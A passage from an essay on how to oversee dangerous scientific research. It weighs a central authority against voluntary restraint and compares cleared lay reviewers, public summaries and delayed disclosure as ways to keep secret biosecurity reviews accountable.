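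Groups can conform voluntarily by discussing a project before acting, voting on it, or deferring to one another, much as scientists and funders have done in refusing to make mirror bacteria. But if one group will not defer, somebody needs the power to stop it. A single authority replaces 20 chances of a reckless decision with one, but its mistakes bind everybody and no rival laboratory can prove it wrong. Polanyi gave the example of the Soviet Union, which halted genetics research for 25 years. An authority would be less dangerous, but easier for a determined group to evade, if it covered only a few named kinds of experiment, was subject to independent appeal, and had powers that expired on a set date.

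### Secrecy and public accountability

Some of the evidence about dangerous research is itself dangerous to publish, which weakens several of these arguments. Polanyi's scientists correct one another because they can all see the results. If only a small team can see them, there is less reason to trust it to govern itself. Citizens cannot judge details that officials hide from them, either. Oversight bodies could combine three methods:

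| Method | What the public gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lay members with security clearance | Someone outside the field sees the evidence before the decision | They cannot fully explain their views, and officials decide whom to clear |
| Published summaries | Everyone can read the reasons and the estimated risk | The writers choose what to leave out |
| Delayed disclosure | Outsiders eventually see more of the record | It comes too late to stop the project, and some details never become safe |

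Cleared lay members offer the most control over a decision that is still being made. The American biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers was already large, so a few lay members would have added little to the risk of a leak. They would have needed some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise to question virologists usefully. After years of private meetings with the same scientists, lay members might also start to think like them. Fixed terms and selection by lot from people willing to undergo the clearance checks would help. A member who disagreed could publish a dissent that left out the hazardous details, much as METR can object to redactions at Anthropic.

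A public summary of a safety review could reach a wide audience while leaving out only the hazardous details, as the biosecurity board first advised for the bird flu papers. It could give the estimated chance of an escape, the source of each number, the safeguards and any disagreement among the reviewers. This would go further than GAO's request for the results of federal risk reviews. The public would still have to trust that the omissions were justified, so lay members with security clearances could certify that each summary was fair.

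Jasanoff cites research showing that openness can make disputes worse, because each side uses the new information to attack the other. In 1998 an American senator had Congress require public access to publicly funded research data, mainly to force Harvard to release data from an air pollution study that supported strict new limits. But the risk of fiercer disputes is a weak reason for secrecy, since people who cannot see the evidence may assume the worst.

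How well delay works depends on the hazard. Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, describing the flaw does much less harm. Nobody can repair human biology that way, and the technique that produced vaccine-resistant mousepox in 2001 is still dangerous. For pathogens, officials could instead release the votes, conflicts of interest and risk estimates after a fixed period, and keep the experimental methods secret for as long as they remain dangerous. Reviewers who knew that outsiders would eventually read their reasoning would have a motive to be careful. A privately funded laboratory with no legal duty to report its work could still avoid all three methods, because the reviewers might never learn of the project.
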